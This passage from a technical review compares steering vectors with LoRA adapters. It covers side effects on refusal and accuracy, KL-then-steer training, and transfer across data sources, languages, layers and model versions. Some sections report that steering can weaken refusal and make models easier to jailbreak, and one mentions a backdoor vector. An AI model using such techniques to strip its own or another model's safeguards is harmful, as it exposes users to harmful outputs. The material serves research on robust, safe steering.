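MMLU accuracy was more stable. Tang and colleagues write that it varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of coefficients. Their ranges for Qwen 2.5 7B (69.6–70.3%) and Qwen 2.5 14B (74.7–76.2%) fit that statement, but their range for Llama (58.0–62.9%) spans 4.9 points. Both figures can be right if the Llama range combines the sycophancy and hallucination series, in which case much of the spread would come from the training data rather than the vector. Otherwise, the vector changed Llama's accuracy by more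 than the stated 2.1 points. Even a 5-point change would be small compared with the 39-point change in refusal on the same model.

Refusal can also fail under prompts that ordinary safety tests leave out. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. The five steering methods mostly preserved general abilities and the refusal of plainly harmful requests. But the steered models became easier to jailbreak, meaning that specially written prompts could more easily get them to answer harmful requests. This happened even when the examples used for steering included refusals of harmful requests.

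Prompting and LoRA fine-tuning can weaken refusal too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering a model towards joy made it easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse, and a prompt asking for joy did the same. A LoRA adapter for neuroticism also made jailbreaks more successful. With joy, the target behaviour itself seems to be the cause, so switching from a vector to a prompt wouldn't avoid the problem. Steering towards anger produced more toxic language but made the model slightly better at protecting private information, possibly because its answers were shorter.

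### Combining steering with training

If steering harms a model because its later layers haven't learned to handle the changed activations, training could prepare them. Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried this in 2024 with KL-then-steer, an early method that combines a LoRA adapter with steering vectors:

1. Take an ordinary request x and add a random steering vector v, with a random strength and sign, to the model's activations. The vectors come from sentences about subjects such as crime or anger, contrasted with harmless ones such as tennis.
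2. Train a rank-128 adapter so that the steered model's next-token probabilities match those of the original, unsteered model. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

   loss = average over v of KL(steered model on x ‖ original model on x)

3. Leave out the vector in some training batches, so that the model also keeps its quality without steering.
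4. After training, steer the model with the vector for the behaviour that is actually wanted, such as refusing harmful requests.

After this procedure, the model still responded to steering on jailbreaks, which differ greatly from the ordinary requests used in training. On Llama 2 7B, the best version reduced successful jailbreaks by 44% compared with the original model. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that test general helpfulness, fell by only 1.5%. The training also helped with a vector against sycophancy. At a given steering strength, the model chose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct answer more often than a model without the training.

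The researchers also considered conditional steering, which is applied only when a classifier flags a request as suspicious. Preserving quality on ordinary requests still matters, because the classifier will sometimes flag a harmless one.

Cooper Stickland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters by DPO on the same pairs of harmless and harmful responses they had used for their refusal vector, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. They report that this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its general capabilities. The ordinary conversation gives training some control over behaviour that the refusal examples don't cover. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on unrelated prompts, could do the same for an adapter trained on any behaviour.

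Later researchers mostly changed how they steer instead of preparing the model to be steered. Raj cites methods that limit the change in the model's output probabilities, rotate activations without changing their length, or use gates to select which dimensions to alter. SKOP, by Luo and colleagues, protects the attention that ordinary tasks depend on.

Yang and colleagues' test of Spherical Steering, one of the rotation methods, shows that keeping activations at their normal length isn't enough to preserve fluency. At its best setting, the method raised the concept score by only 0.08 points on Gemma 2 2B and lowered fluency by 0.23. On the 9B model, the concept score rose by 0.03 and fluency fell by 0.07. SteerScope doesn't include KL-then-steer, so it doesn't test whether preparing the model in advance would let steering match a prompt's balance of effect and side effects.

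## Whether the effect carries over to data of another origin

A developer who builds a vector or an adapter from survey questions will eventually apply it to messages from users. These differ from survey questions in subject, format, authorship and often language, and the intervention may work less well on them. To find out, the developer builds the intervention on data of one origin, A, and chooses the layer, strength and other settings using only data from A. The developer then keeps the settings fixed and tests the intervention on new prompts from A and on prompts from another origin, B. Tuning the strength again on B would only show whether the intervention can work there after readjustment.

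Most of the experiments below test steering alone. SteerScope, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, also covers LoRA, but it varies only the language of the test prompts and the number and choice of training examples.

### The build-by-test matrix and retention

Building a second intervention on B and testing it on both origins gives four results in total. With more origins, the results form a build-by-test matrix, which has a row for each origin that supplied the examples and a column for each origin that supplied the test prompts. Let G(A→B) be the gain over the unmodified model when an intervention built on A runs on prompts from B. Retention is then

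retention from A to B = G(A→B) / G(A→A)

A value of 1 means the intervention works equally well on both origins, 0 means it has no effect on B, and a negative value means its effect reverses on B. Each gain needs its own baseline because the unmodified model may already behave differently on the two kinds of prompt.

A weak effect can have high retention. On Gemma 2 9B, Yang and colleagues tested a vector taken from the weights of a linear classifier. On a scale from 0 to 2, it raised the model's score by 0.21 on English prompts and by 0.26 on prompts in four other languages, so its retention was 1.23. The LoRA adapter raised the score by 0.69 in English and 0.65 in the other languages. Its retention was lower, at 0.94, but its effect in the other languages was two and a half times as large as the vector's.

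The ratio also becomes unreliable when the gain on A is close to zero. If an intervention gains 0.05 on both origins, but the figure for A could be off by 0.03 in either direction, retention could be anything from 0.6 to 2.5. Yang and colleagues therefore report retention only for methods that gain at least 0.1 in English.

Retention has a less obvious problem, which is that it depends on how easily the behaviour changes on B. Suppose that every vector, wherever it comes from, gains 6 points on A and 26 on B. The vector built on A then has a retention of 26/6 = 4.3 and the one built on B has a retention of 6/26 = 0.23, although the two are equally good. Comparing results within one column of the matrix avoids this:

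column ratio = G(A→B) / G(B→B)

In the example, this ratio is 1 in both directions. The developer can use the ratio to see how much better an intervention built on B would have done, and so decide whether collecting examples from B is worth the effort.

### Datasets and cues in chain-of-thought steering

The gains of 6 and 26 points come from an experiment by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), reported in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They steered models to be more open about what influences their answers. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. The researchers used multiple-choice questions with an added cue pointing to a wrong option, and checked whether the models mentioned the cue in their reasoning. The cue was a remark that a Stanford professor favours that option, a block of metadata, a hint about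 the grader or an improperly obtained tip.

They built vectors from each of the four cues on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the Stanford cue, they also built vectors from MMLU and from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. The main vectors were differences of means between the model's own responses that mentioned the cue and those that did not. The measure was

(responses that began to mention the cue − responses that stopped mentioning it) / all responses

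Only the largest of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, responded reliably. With the Stanford cue, it gained 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA when each vector was tested on the dataset it came from. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed, and the results for Qwen 3.5 9B depended on the dataset and the cue.

The two build-by-test matrices, one for cues and one for datasets, show that the test setting mattered much more than the setting the vector came from. Across all three models, the gain G(A→B) correlated strongly with G(B→B) (0.87 for cues and 0.97 for datasets) but only weakly with G(A→A) (0.11 and 0.22). The Qwen vectors built on BBH and MMLU had almost no effect on those datasets, yet they increased mentions of the cue on GPQA. Retention would be meaningless for these vectors because its denominator would be close to zero.

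The high correlations are partly an artefact, because Nguyen and colleagues measured G(A→B) and G(B→B) on the same questions and against the same unsteered responses. If those responses happen to mention few cues, both gains look large. To remove this shared error, they measured each gain on a different half of the questions. The correlation fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets. Part of that fall comes from the smaller samples, and after a correction for sampling noise, both figures were compatible with a perfect correlation. The correction is imprecise for cues, because their true effects on GPQA differ little from one another. The evidence that the test setting dominates is therefore good for datasets and weaker for cues.

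The choice of layer complicates the comparison between datasets. Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer separately for each build setting, using a classifier that fitted its training data perfectly but was only modestly better than chance on new GPQA questions. For Gemma 3 12B, the layers for the four GPQA cues ranged from 7 to 41. The gains of 26, 10 and 6 points therefore reflect different layers as well as different datasets. But the choice of layer can't explain the differences between columns of a matrix, because every column contains the same vectors, each applied at the same layer throughout.

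On MMLU, Gemma 3 12B chose the cued answer in 32% of cases without steering and 35% with it. Among those cases, the share in which its reasoning left out the cue fell from 31% to 5%. If the vector increased mentions of the cue simply by drawing the model's attention to it, the model should also have followed the cue more often, which it did only slightly. All these figures rely on the judgements of a single language model, which the researchers did not check against human ratings.

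### One vector on five sets of knowledge conflicts

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, came closer to the test with fixed settings. They studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. For example, a prompt might state that the capital of France is Lyon and then ask for the capital. The model can answer from memory (Paris) or from the prompt (Lyon).

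Their vector is the mean activation on the question alone minus the mean activation on the passage and question together, both at the last token. Adding it pushes the model to answer from memory, and subtracting it pushes the model to answer from the passage. They chose the direction and strengths on the NQ-Swap dataset and applied them unchanged to four others. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that came from the intended source. Retention is the gain on each dataset divided by the gain on NQ-Swap.

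| Test set | Memory, unsteered | Memory, steered | Retention | Passage, unsteered | Passage, steered | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 33.7 | 56.8 | 1 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 1 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | 60.0 | 0.60 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 1.16 |
| ParaConflict | 15.8 | 83.9 | 2.95 | 81.4 | 90.8 | 1.54 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 | 38.9 | 0.14 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 0.11 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 | 75.4 | 0.38 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 3.82 |

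All eight changes on the new datasets have the intended sign, but retention ranges from 0.11 to 3.82 for a single vector. Some of this range reflects how much room the model had to change. On ParaConflict, it rarely answered from memory to begin with, so pushing it towards memory could have a large effect. On MemoTrap, which tests whether a model falls back on memorised text, pushing it towards the passage produced the larger gain. On CounterFact, the vector barely worked in either direction, although the model often answered from memory and often from the passage, so lack of room does not explain that result.

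In Lou and colleagues' in-domain test on MacNoise, steering gained 11.4 points towards memory and 5.5 towards the passage. The vector from NQ-Swap gained 13.8 and 7.1 points on MacNoise, which gives column ratios of about 1.2 and 1.3. It did at least as well as a vector from MacNoise itself, so the retention of 0.60 does not show that it lost much of its power on that dataset. The same comparison for CounterFact would show whether the small effect there comes from the vector or the dataset.

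Lou and colleagues also subtracted the NQ-Swap direction, without refitting it, on seven more complex benchmarks in which the model has to use retrieved documents, long conversations or explicit rules. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score on RGB rose from 62% to 82%. RGB is structured much like NQ-Swap, since it supplies documents with deliberately false statements. The other six scores rose by 0.4 to 4.7 points, and the smallest gains, on two tests of rule following, are hard to distinguish from noise. The vector worked on a wide range of tasks, but its effect was much larger where the prompt still contradicted the model's memory.

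Side effects can carry over as well. The fixed vectors reduced accuracy on all four new datasets on questions without a conflicting passage, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. On MacNoise, accuracy fell to 86.7% with the push towards the passage and to 80.8% with the push towards memory, even though answering from memory was the right thing to do.

### A toxicity vector from another corpus

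Sometimes a developer has no examples from the target setting and has to use data from elsewhere. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, tested whether this works for reducing toxic language. They fitted one set of vectors on TET, a collection of prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, and another on Jigsaw, a corpus of comments written by people, then tested both on TET. They did this with a difference of means at every layer and with their own method, LocUS, which steers only a few attention heads, and only along directions that correspond to words related to toxicity. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers.

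| Model | Unsteered | Difference of means from TET | Difference of means from Jigsaw | LocUS from TET | LocUS from Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The Jigsaw vectors did slightly worse than the TET vectors on two models and slightly better on the third, with column ratios between 0.81 and 1.11. Tallini and colleagues don't report how well the Jigsaw vectors work on Jigsaw, so retention can't be calculated.

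This result is somewhat weaker evidence than Lou and colleagues' result, because the steering strengths differ between the two sets of vectors. On Mistral 7B, for example, LocUS used 42 heads and a coefficient of 1 with the vectors from TET, but 19 heads and a coefficient of 0.5 with those from Jigsaw. If the researchers chose these strengths on validation prompts from TET, the experiment shows only that a direction from Jigsaw works on TET after its strength is readjusted. A developer would need a few prompts from the new setting to make the same adjustment.

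### Changes of wording and language

The results so far are averages over many prompts, and an average can hide opposite effects. Bodin and colleagues cite two studies of the reliability of steering vectors, by Tan and colleagues in 2024 and Braun and colleagues in 2025, for the finding that a vector's effect can vary between inputs, fail when the prompt changes, or reverse, which is known as anti-steering. The chain-of-thought result for Gemma 3 12B on GPQA with the Stanford cue may be an example. Steering made the model begin to mention the cue in 22% of responses and stop mentioning it in 16%, a net gain of 6 points. Some of these changes may come from disturbing the model at all, since a small disturbance early in a long response can alter everything after it.

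Bodin and colleagues report that Braun and colleagues found a steering vector works more reliably when the positive and negative activations are well separated and the differences between them are consistent. Bas and Novak found almost no relation between the strength of steering and the distance between the two groups of activations. The findings are compatible if consistency matters more than distance. Two groups can have distant means and still overlap, and the vector then describes few individual examples well.

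SteerScope measures how the effect changes when the prompts are in another language. Yang and colleagues built every intervention from English data and chose its strength on English prompts. They tested it on matching prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, with 20 instructions for each of 50 text concepts. The table gives the gain over the unsteered model in the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency. The non-English figures are averages over the four other languages.

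| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other | 2B, retention | 9B, English | 9B, other | 9B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
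| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

LoRA retained twice as much of its gain as the difference of means on the 2B model but only slightly more on the 9B model. Full fine-tuning retained less than LoRA, but its scores cover just 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model, so this isn't good evidence that LoRA carries over better. The best steering method, A-PSR, matched LoRA on both models, so not all steering methods have low retention.

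The separate grades help to explain why the difference of means lost more than LoRA in the new languages. On the 2B model, the difference of means raised the concept grade by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, so the intended effect carried over completely. But its loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and its loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. LoRA's loss of relevance also grew, from 0.30 to 0.47, but its loss of fluency rose only from 0.03 to 0.06. The mathematics of the two methods might suggest the opposite ranking, because a steering vector adds the same shift to a Korean prompt as to an English one, whereas the adapter adds BAx, which could be small for inputs unlike those in its training data.

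The concept gain changed little for most methods in the new languages. Of the 13 methods that gained at least 0.1 in English on the 2B model, 11 lost more relevance in the new languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. A strength that is safe in English may therefore be too high in Korean. Yang and colleagues kept the strengths fixed, so their results don't show whether a lower strength would have restored the quality of the text.

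It isn't clear why the difference of means did so much better on the larger model. The vector acted at a relatively late layer of the 2B model, and later layers may be more closely tied to the language of the output. But the layer can't be the whole explanation, because S-PSR acted at the same layer of the 2B model and had a retention of 0.82, and ReFT-r1 did no better on the 9B model than on the 2B.

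The three grading prompts also don't cover whether the answer is in the user's language, though users would notice the wrong language immediately. A model with an adapter trained on English responses might answer a Korean user in English and still get full marks. This could inflate the retention of any method that favours English. LoRA is a likely example because it learns to reproduce its training responses. Automatically checking the language of each answer would show whether this happens.

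### Examples from the model's own training

Data origin also includes whether the model has already trained on the examples. Bodin and colleagues propose that steering works best with examples from the model's own fine-tuning data, because those examples shaped the behaviour. They call this genesis steering and tested it on refusal with Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public.

Bodin and colleagues built one vector from each of seven datasets, using 128 requests with refusals and 128 with compliant answers. Three of the datasets were part of Tülu's training data. They tested whether the vectors could make the model comply with harmful requests from two benchmarks and refuse harmless ones from three others, trying every whole-number strength up to 12 for harmful requests and 8 for harmless ones. Steerability is the share of prompts on which at least one strength produced the intended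 change without ruining the text, averaged over the two directions. As a control, they ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't known to have been trained on any of the seven datasets.

| Source of the vector | In Tülu's training data | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot, part used in training | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
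| CoCoNot, part left out | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

The individual scores on Tülu count against the proposal, although the averages seem to support it (0.957 for the three training sets and 0.891 for the four others). HH-RLHF, which Tülu was not trained on, scored higher than two of the three training sets. The two parts of CoCoNot provide the cleanest comparison, since they come from one dataset and differ mainly in whether Tülu was trained on them. They scored 0.924 and 0.928, each with a margin of 0.013.

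The results on Llama, the control model, are even stronger evidence against the proposal. If training on the examples made them better for steering, the advantage of the three training sets should shrink or disappear on Llama. Instead, it grew from 0.066 to 0.091. The order of the datasets was also nearly the same on both models, except that PKU-SafeRLHF dropped from fourth to sixth. The three training sets are probably just good datasets for steering, whichever model uses them. Bodin and colleagues note that these sets worked better on both models and conclude that the choice of steering data matters.

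The control is imperfect because Tülu and Llama share a base model and Llama's fine-tuning data are secret. The measure is also generous, since it counts a prompt as a success if any strength works, whereas a developer has to fix one strength for all prompts. Several scores are too close to 1 to leave much room for differences. A small benefit from using the model's own training data is therefore hard to rule out, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a large one.

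### Who wrote the examples

Examples for steering can come from the model itself, from another model or from people. The model's own text should give activations that resemble those during normal use, but producing it is more work because the model has to generate many responses and somebody has to label them.

Nguyen and colleagues compared vectors built from the model's own labelled reasoning with vectors built from ready-made templates, in which the reasoning either mentions the cue or ignores it. The templates required no model responses or labels. On GPQA, the average gains from the two kinds of vector differed by at most 2 points on every model. On Gemma 3 12B, the vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.80. The agreement is weak evidence on the two smaller models, because neither vector had much effect there. On MMLU, where the effect on Gemma 3 12B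 was largest, all four methods for building a vector produced gains of 24 to 28 points. One of these methods trained the vector to produce a single sentence in which the model decides to consider the hints in the problem, without naming any particular cue.

Who wrote the training data may matter more for LoRA than for steering, because an adapter learns the writer's style along with the target behaviour. An adapter trained on the model's own responses would have less unfamiliar style to learn. Nguyen and colleagues did not train adapters, so their results can't confirm this difference between the methods.

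### The number and choice of examples

Borrowing examples from another origin is most tempting when the developer has only a few from the right one. How many are enough depends on both the method and the model. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues express the effect of a small training set as a share of the effect with all 144 examples:

100 × gain with n examples / gain with 144 examples

By this measure, the difference of means copes well with little data. But a share of a small gain may be practically nothing, which is the same weakness that retention has. The absolute gains with 24 examples give a more mixed picture:

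| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With 24 examples, LoRA was far better than the difference of means on the 2B model but worse on the 9B model, so the advantage of extracted vectors on small datasets doesn't hold for both models. LoRA's poor result on the larger model may come from its training settings, such as the much higher learning rate. Yang and colleagues also list a fixed 24 passes through the data for LoRA, and if they kept that number for the small sets, the adapter received fewer updates as well as fewer examples. Neither explanation is certain, but both could easily be tested before concluding that 24 examples are too few for an adapter.

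The choice of examples matters too, even when they all come from the same source. Yang and colleagues drew five sets of 24 examples and measured how much each concept's gain varied between sets. On the 2B model, the average standard deviation was 0.10 for LoRA and 0.04 for the difference of means. The difference of means had an average gain of only 0.03, so whether a vector appeared to work depended heavily on which examples were used to compute it. If a LoRA adapter for one concept does 0.1 points worse with examples from a new source, the cause may be the particular examples rather than their origin.

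### A matrix for vectors and adapters

SteerScope shows that LoRA's effect carried over to other languages at least as well as that of a difference of means, but each method in that test has only one row of the matrix, for English. The experiments on datasets, cues, authorship and earlier training have no adapters at all. A comparison of both methods could use sycophancy and four origins:

| Origin | Format | Language | Writer of the prompts and responses |
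|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiple choice | English | A language model |
| B | Conversation | English | A language model |
| C | Conversation | Korean | A language model |
| D | Conversation | English | People |

Set B differs from each of the other three sets in one property, so a loss of effect between B and C would suggest that language matters, and a loss of effect between B and D would suggest that authorship does. The model's own responses to B's prompts could form a fifth training set. This would add a row but no column, because its test prompts would be the same as B's.

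The researcher builds a vector and an adapter from each of the five sets and chooses their strengths so that both have the same gain, G(A→A), on held-out prompts of the origin they were built on. These settings stay fixed for the other columns. Because the gains are equal, the method with the higher retention also has the larger effect on B. Otherwise, a weak vector with high retention could look better than a strong adapter that has a larger effect on the new data.

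Column A needs separate treatment because a shift between two answer letters and a change in written answers are not measured on a common scale. Retention from A to B would divide one by the other. The column ratio avoids this problem because it compares results on the same test. The researcher should also check the form of the answers, since an adapter trained on single-letter responses might start to answer conversations with a letter, which could pass for success if only sycophancy is measured.

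Computing each vector and training each adapter five times, on different subsets of examples, would show how much of a difference between origins is due to chance. That makes 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 interventions, which would produce 40,000 answers with 200 test prompts in each of the four columns. Adding a trained vector as a third method would raise this to 60,000. Each answer needs to be graded for relevance and fluency as well as sycophancy, because in SteerScope the difference of means kept its full effect on the concept in other languages while the surrounding text got worse.

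## Whether the effect carries over to other layers, related models and later training

A developer may want to add a steering vector at another layer, reuse it on the next version of the model, or release a steered model that customers will train further. Nearly all the evidence on such changes is about steering vectors, so conclusions about LoRA adapters are mostly inferred.

### Where a vector comes from and where it goes

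A developer can extract a steering vector at one layer and add it at another. With LoRA, the developer chooses which layers get a pair of matrices. Training then makes each pair specific to its layer, because it adjusts matrix A to that layer's inputs.

A vector can work at a layer it didn't come from because each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If a block turns h into h + F(h), a small shift δ in its input becomes approximately

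δ + Jδ = (I + J)δ

in its output, where J is the matrix of F's derivatives. The original δ is still there, and Jδ is the block's reaction to it. After n blocks the shift is

(I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)δ

so the reactions accumulate and usually turn the shift away from δ. A vector added at layer 13 reaches layer 20 in this altered form. Adding the same vector directly at layer 20 leaves out the reactions of the seven blocks in between. Leaving out one or two blocks may matter little, but the difference tends to grow with distance.

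Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured how quickly this happens. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen 2.5 Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then ran a model with one layer's vector, recorded the shift it caused at a later layer, and compared that shift with the later layer's own trained vector. The table gives the cosine similarities for the layer-14 vector.

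| Layers later | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

After a few layers, the shift has little in common with the vector that training finds at that layer. This alone doesn't show that the early vector would fail at the later layer, since Wang and colleagues found very different vectors that produced the same behaviour. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained new vectors, constrained to be perpendicular to the original ones, at layers 14 and 15 of the Qwen model. These improved accuracy less than the originals, so direction did matter in this case.

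They also tested one move directly, by adding the vector trained for the second-to-last layer one block later, after the last block. On both models, it did worse there than at its original layer, but about as well as the vector trained for the last layer. Measured by the column ratio, the vector lost almost nothing in the move, and the last layer was a worse place to steer.

### A grid of layers

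Most layer sweeps extract and add the vector at the same layer. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that, in such a sweep on validation data, the best layer was much the same across many datasets (13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat). *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares single layers, ranges of layers and all layers, but vectors transferred between image and text generation are still added at the layers they were extracted from.

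A classifier on the activations can't always replace a sweep over the layers. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), a classifier separated the two kinds of example perfectly at all 14 candidate layers, so the researchers had no reason to prefer any of them and used the middle one.

Separating the two choices requires a grid, with a row for each extraction layer and a column for each layer at which the vector is added:

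1. Extract a vector at each of eight layers. One pass over the examples is enough, because the model computes every layer's activations anyway.
2. Add each vector at each of the eight layers, which gives 64 combinations. With 200 prompts, this takes 12,800 answers at one strength.
3. Divide each gain by the gain of the vector extracted at the layer where steering takes place. A ratio of 1 means that the borrowed vector works as well as the layer's own.
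4. On the same examples, train eight LoRA adapters, each limited to one of the eight layers, and compare their gains with those on the grid's diagonal.

A layer is good for steering if its column has high gains in every row, and good for extraction if its row has high gains in every column. Comparing the single-layer adapters shows whether LoRA works best at the same depth, although the best depth may vary with the task, as Wang and colleagues found. One could also load an adapter trained at layer 10 into layer 15, since the matrices usually have the same shape at both layers. The moved adapter would probably do worse than a moved vector, because its A matrix would receive inputs it wasn't trained on.

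Strength needs rescaling at every layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the lengths of raw vectors varied more than a hundredfold between layers. The activations differ in length too. If their typical length were 20 at layer 13 and 60 at layer 20, a vector of length 4 would be a relative push of 0.2 at layer 13 and only 0.07 at layer 20. A fair grid uses a vector v of length 1 and Raj's relative strength η:

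h' = h + η · (mean ‖h‖ at the layer where steering takes place) · v

The risk-taking study instead multiplies v by the standard deviation of the activations along v, so directions in which the activations vary little get a smaller push. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which concerns a speech model, scales the push by the median length of each layer's activations so that a coefficient means the same at every depth. But its published code also multiplies the push by a factor that falls steadily to zero at layer 31, so equal coefficients give later layers a weaker relative push.

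### What vectors do at different layers

*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reported that a trained vector could make GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence almost perfectly from any layer except the first and last. Sinii and colleagues later found a similar pattern for mathematical reasoning, a harder task. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. All rows except the second use sampling, in which the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

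| Intervention | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| None, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Part of these gains may come from steering making the model's choices less random, because the original models improve by about 10 points when decoding always picks the most likely token. When the steered models were run the same way, the best single-layer vectors scored 43.9 and 26.6, leaving a gain of 19 points for Qwen but only 5 for Llama.

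On Qwen, the last-layer vector achieved about half the gain of full fine-tuning, mainly by raising the probability of "To" as the first token of the answer. No block follows the vector, so it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. When Sinii and colleagues started the original model's answers with "To", without steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. On Llama, the last-layer vector favoured "Step". With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector, probably because the vector also disturbed every later token. A comparison that steers only at the last layer may therefore measure little more than the effect of the answer's first word.

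The second-to-last vector passes through one more block, and most of its effect comes from that block's MLP. On Qwen, adding the vector after the block's attention part preserved more than half of the gain. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one attention head had little effect, while adding it to the values of one particular head produced the full gain. Values are the vectors that attention averages, using weights aₜ that sum to 1. If s is the steering vector and W_V the matrix that computes the values, then

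Σ aₜW_V(hₜ + s) = Σ aₜW_Vhₜ + W_Vs

so the extra term is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. The vector hardly changed which earlier tokens the model drew on, unlike the backdoor vector of Wang and colleagues. On Llama, about 70% of the gain bypassed attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

Neighbouring layers can still differ a lot. In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, because a vector added just after that step worked well. Testing only layers 16 and 24 would wrongly suggest that steering fails throughout the later part of the model.

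### Moving vectors to a related model

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between versions of the same model: the base version, which has only learned to predict text, the instruction-tuned version and, for Qwen, a version specialised in mathematics. All versions of a given size have the same width and number of layers, so each vector can go to the same layer in another version. The model that a vector was trained on is the donor, and the model that receives it is the recipient. The measure is

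(recipient with donor's vectors − recipient alone) / (recipient with its own vectors − recipient alone)

This is the column ratio with models in place of data origins. The vectors act at all layers.

| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B math | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
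| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B instruct | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B math | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.74 | 1 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 transfers improved accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. Vectors from a base model kept 55–94% of the gain when applied to the instruction-tuned version, while transfers in the opposite direction kept only 28–38%. One possible reason is that a base model's vectors must also add behaviours such as working in steps and stating a final answer. An instruction-tuned model already does these things, so its vectors need not add them.

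Some of the ratios are calculated from small differences. The −0.34 for Qwen 2.5 7B represents a fall in accuracy of only one point, from 35.8% to 34.8%. The ratio is large because the model's own vectors improved accuracy by just 3 points.

The 0.74 for Llama depends on the chat template. In that test, the instruction-tuned model used the base model's plain-text template and scored 3.3% without vectors. With a template that marks conversation turns with special tokens, it scored 11.8% without vectors and 11.7% with the base model's vectors, so the vectors' benefit didn't carry over. The vectors may work only with the template used in their training, or they may mainly have compensated for a template that didn't suit the model. A developer who moves a vector to another model should test it with the template that model will use in practice.

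Vectors can also survive a change of both model and language. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which trains a vector much as DPO trains an adapter. For each question they take a response that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and compute

m(v) = log [P(target | v) / P(target)] − log [P(opposite | v) / P(opposite)]

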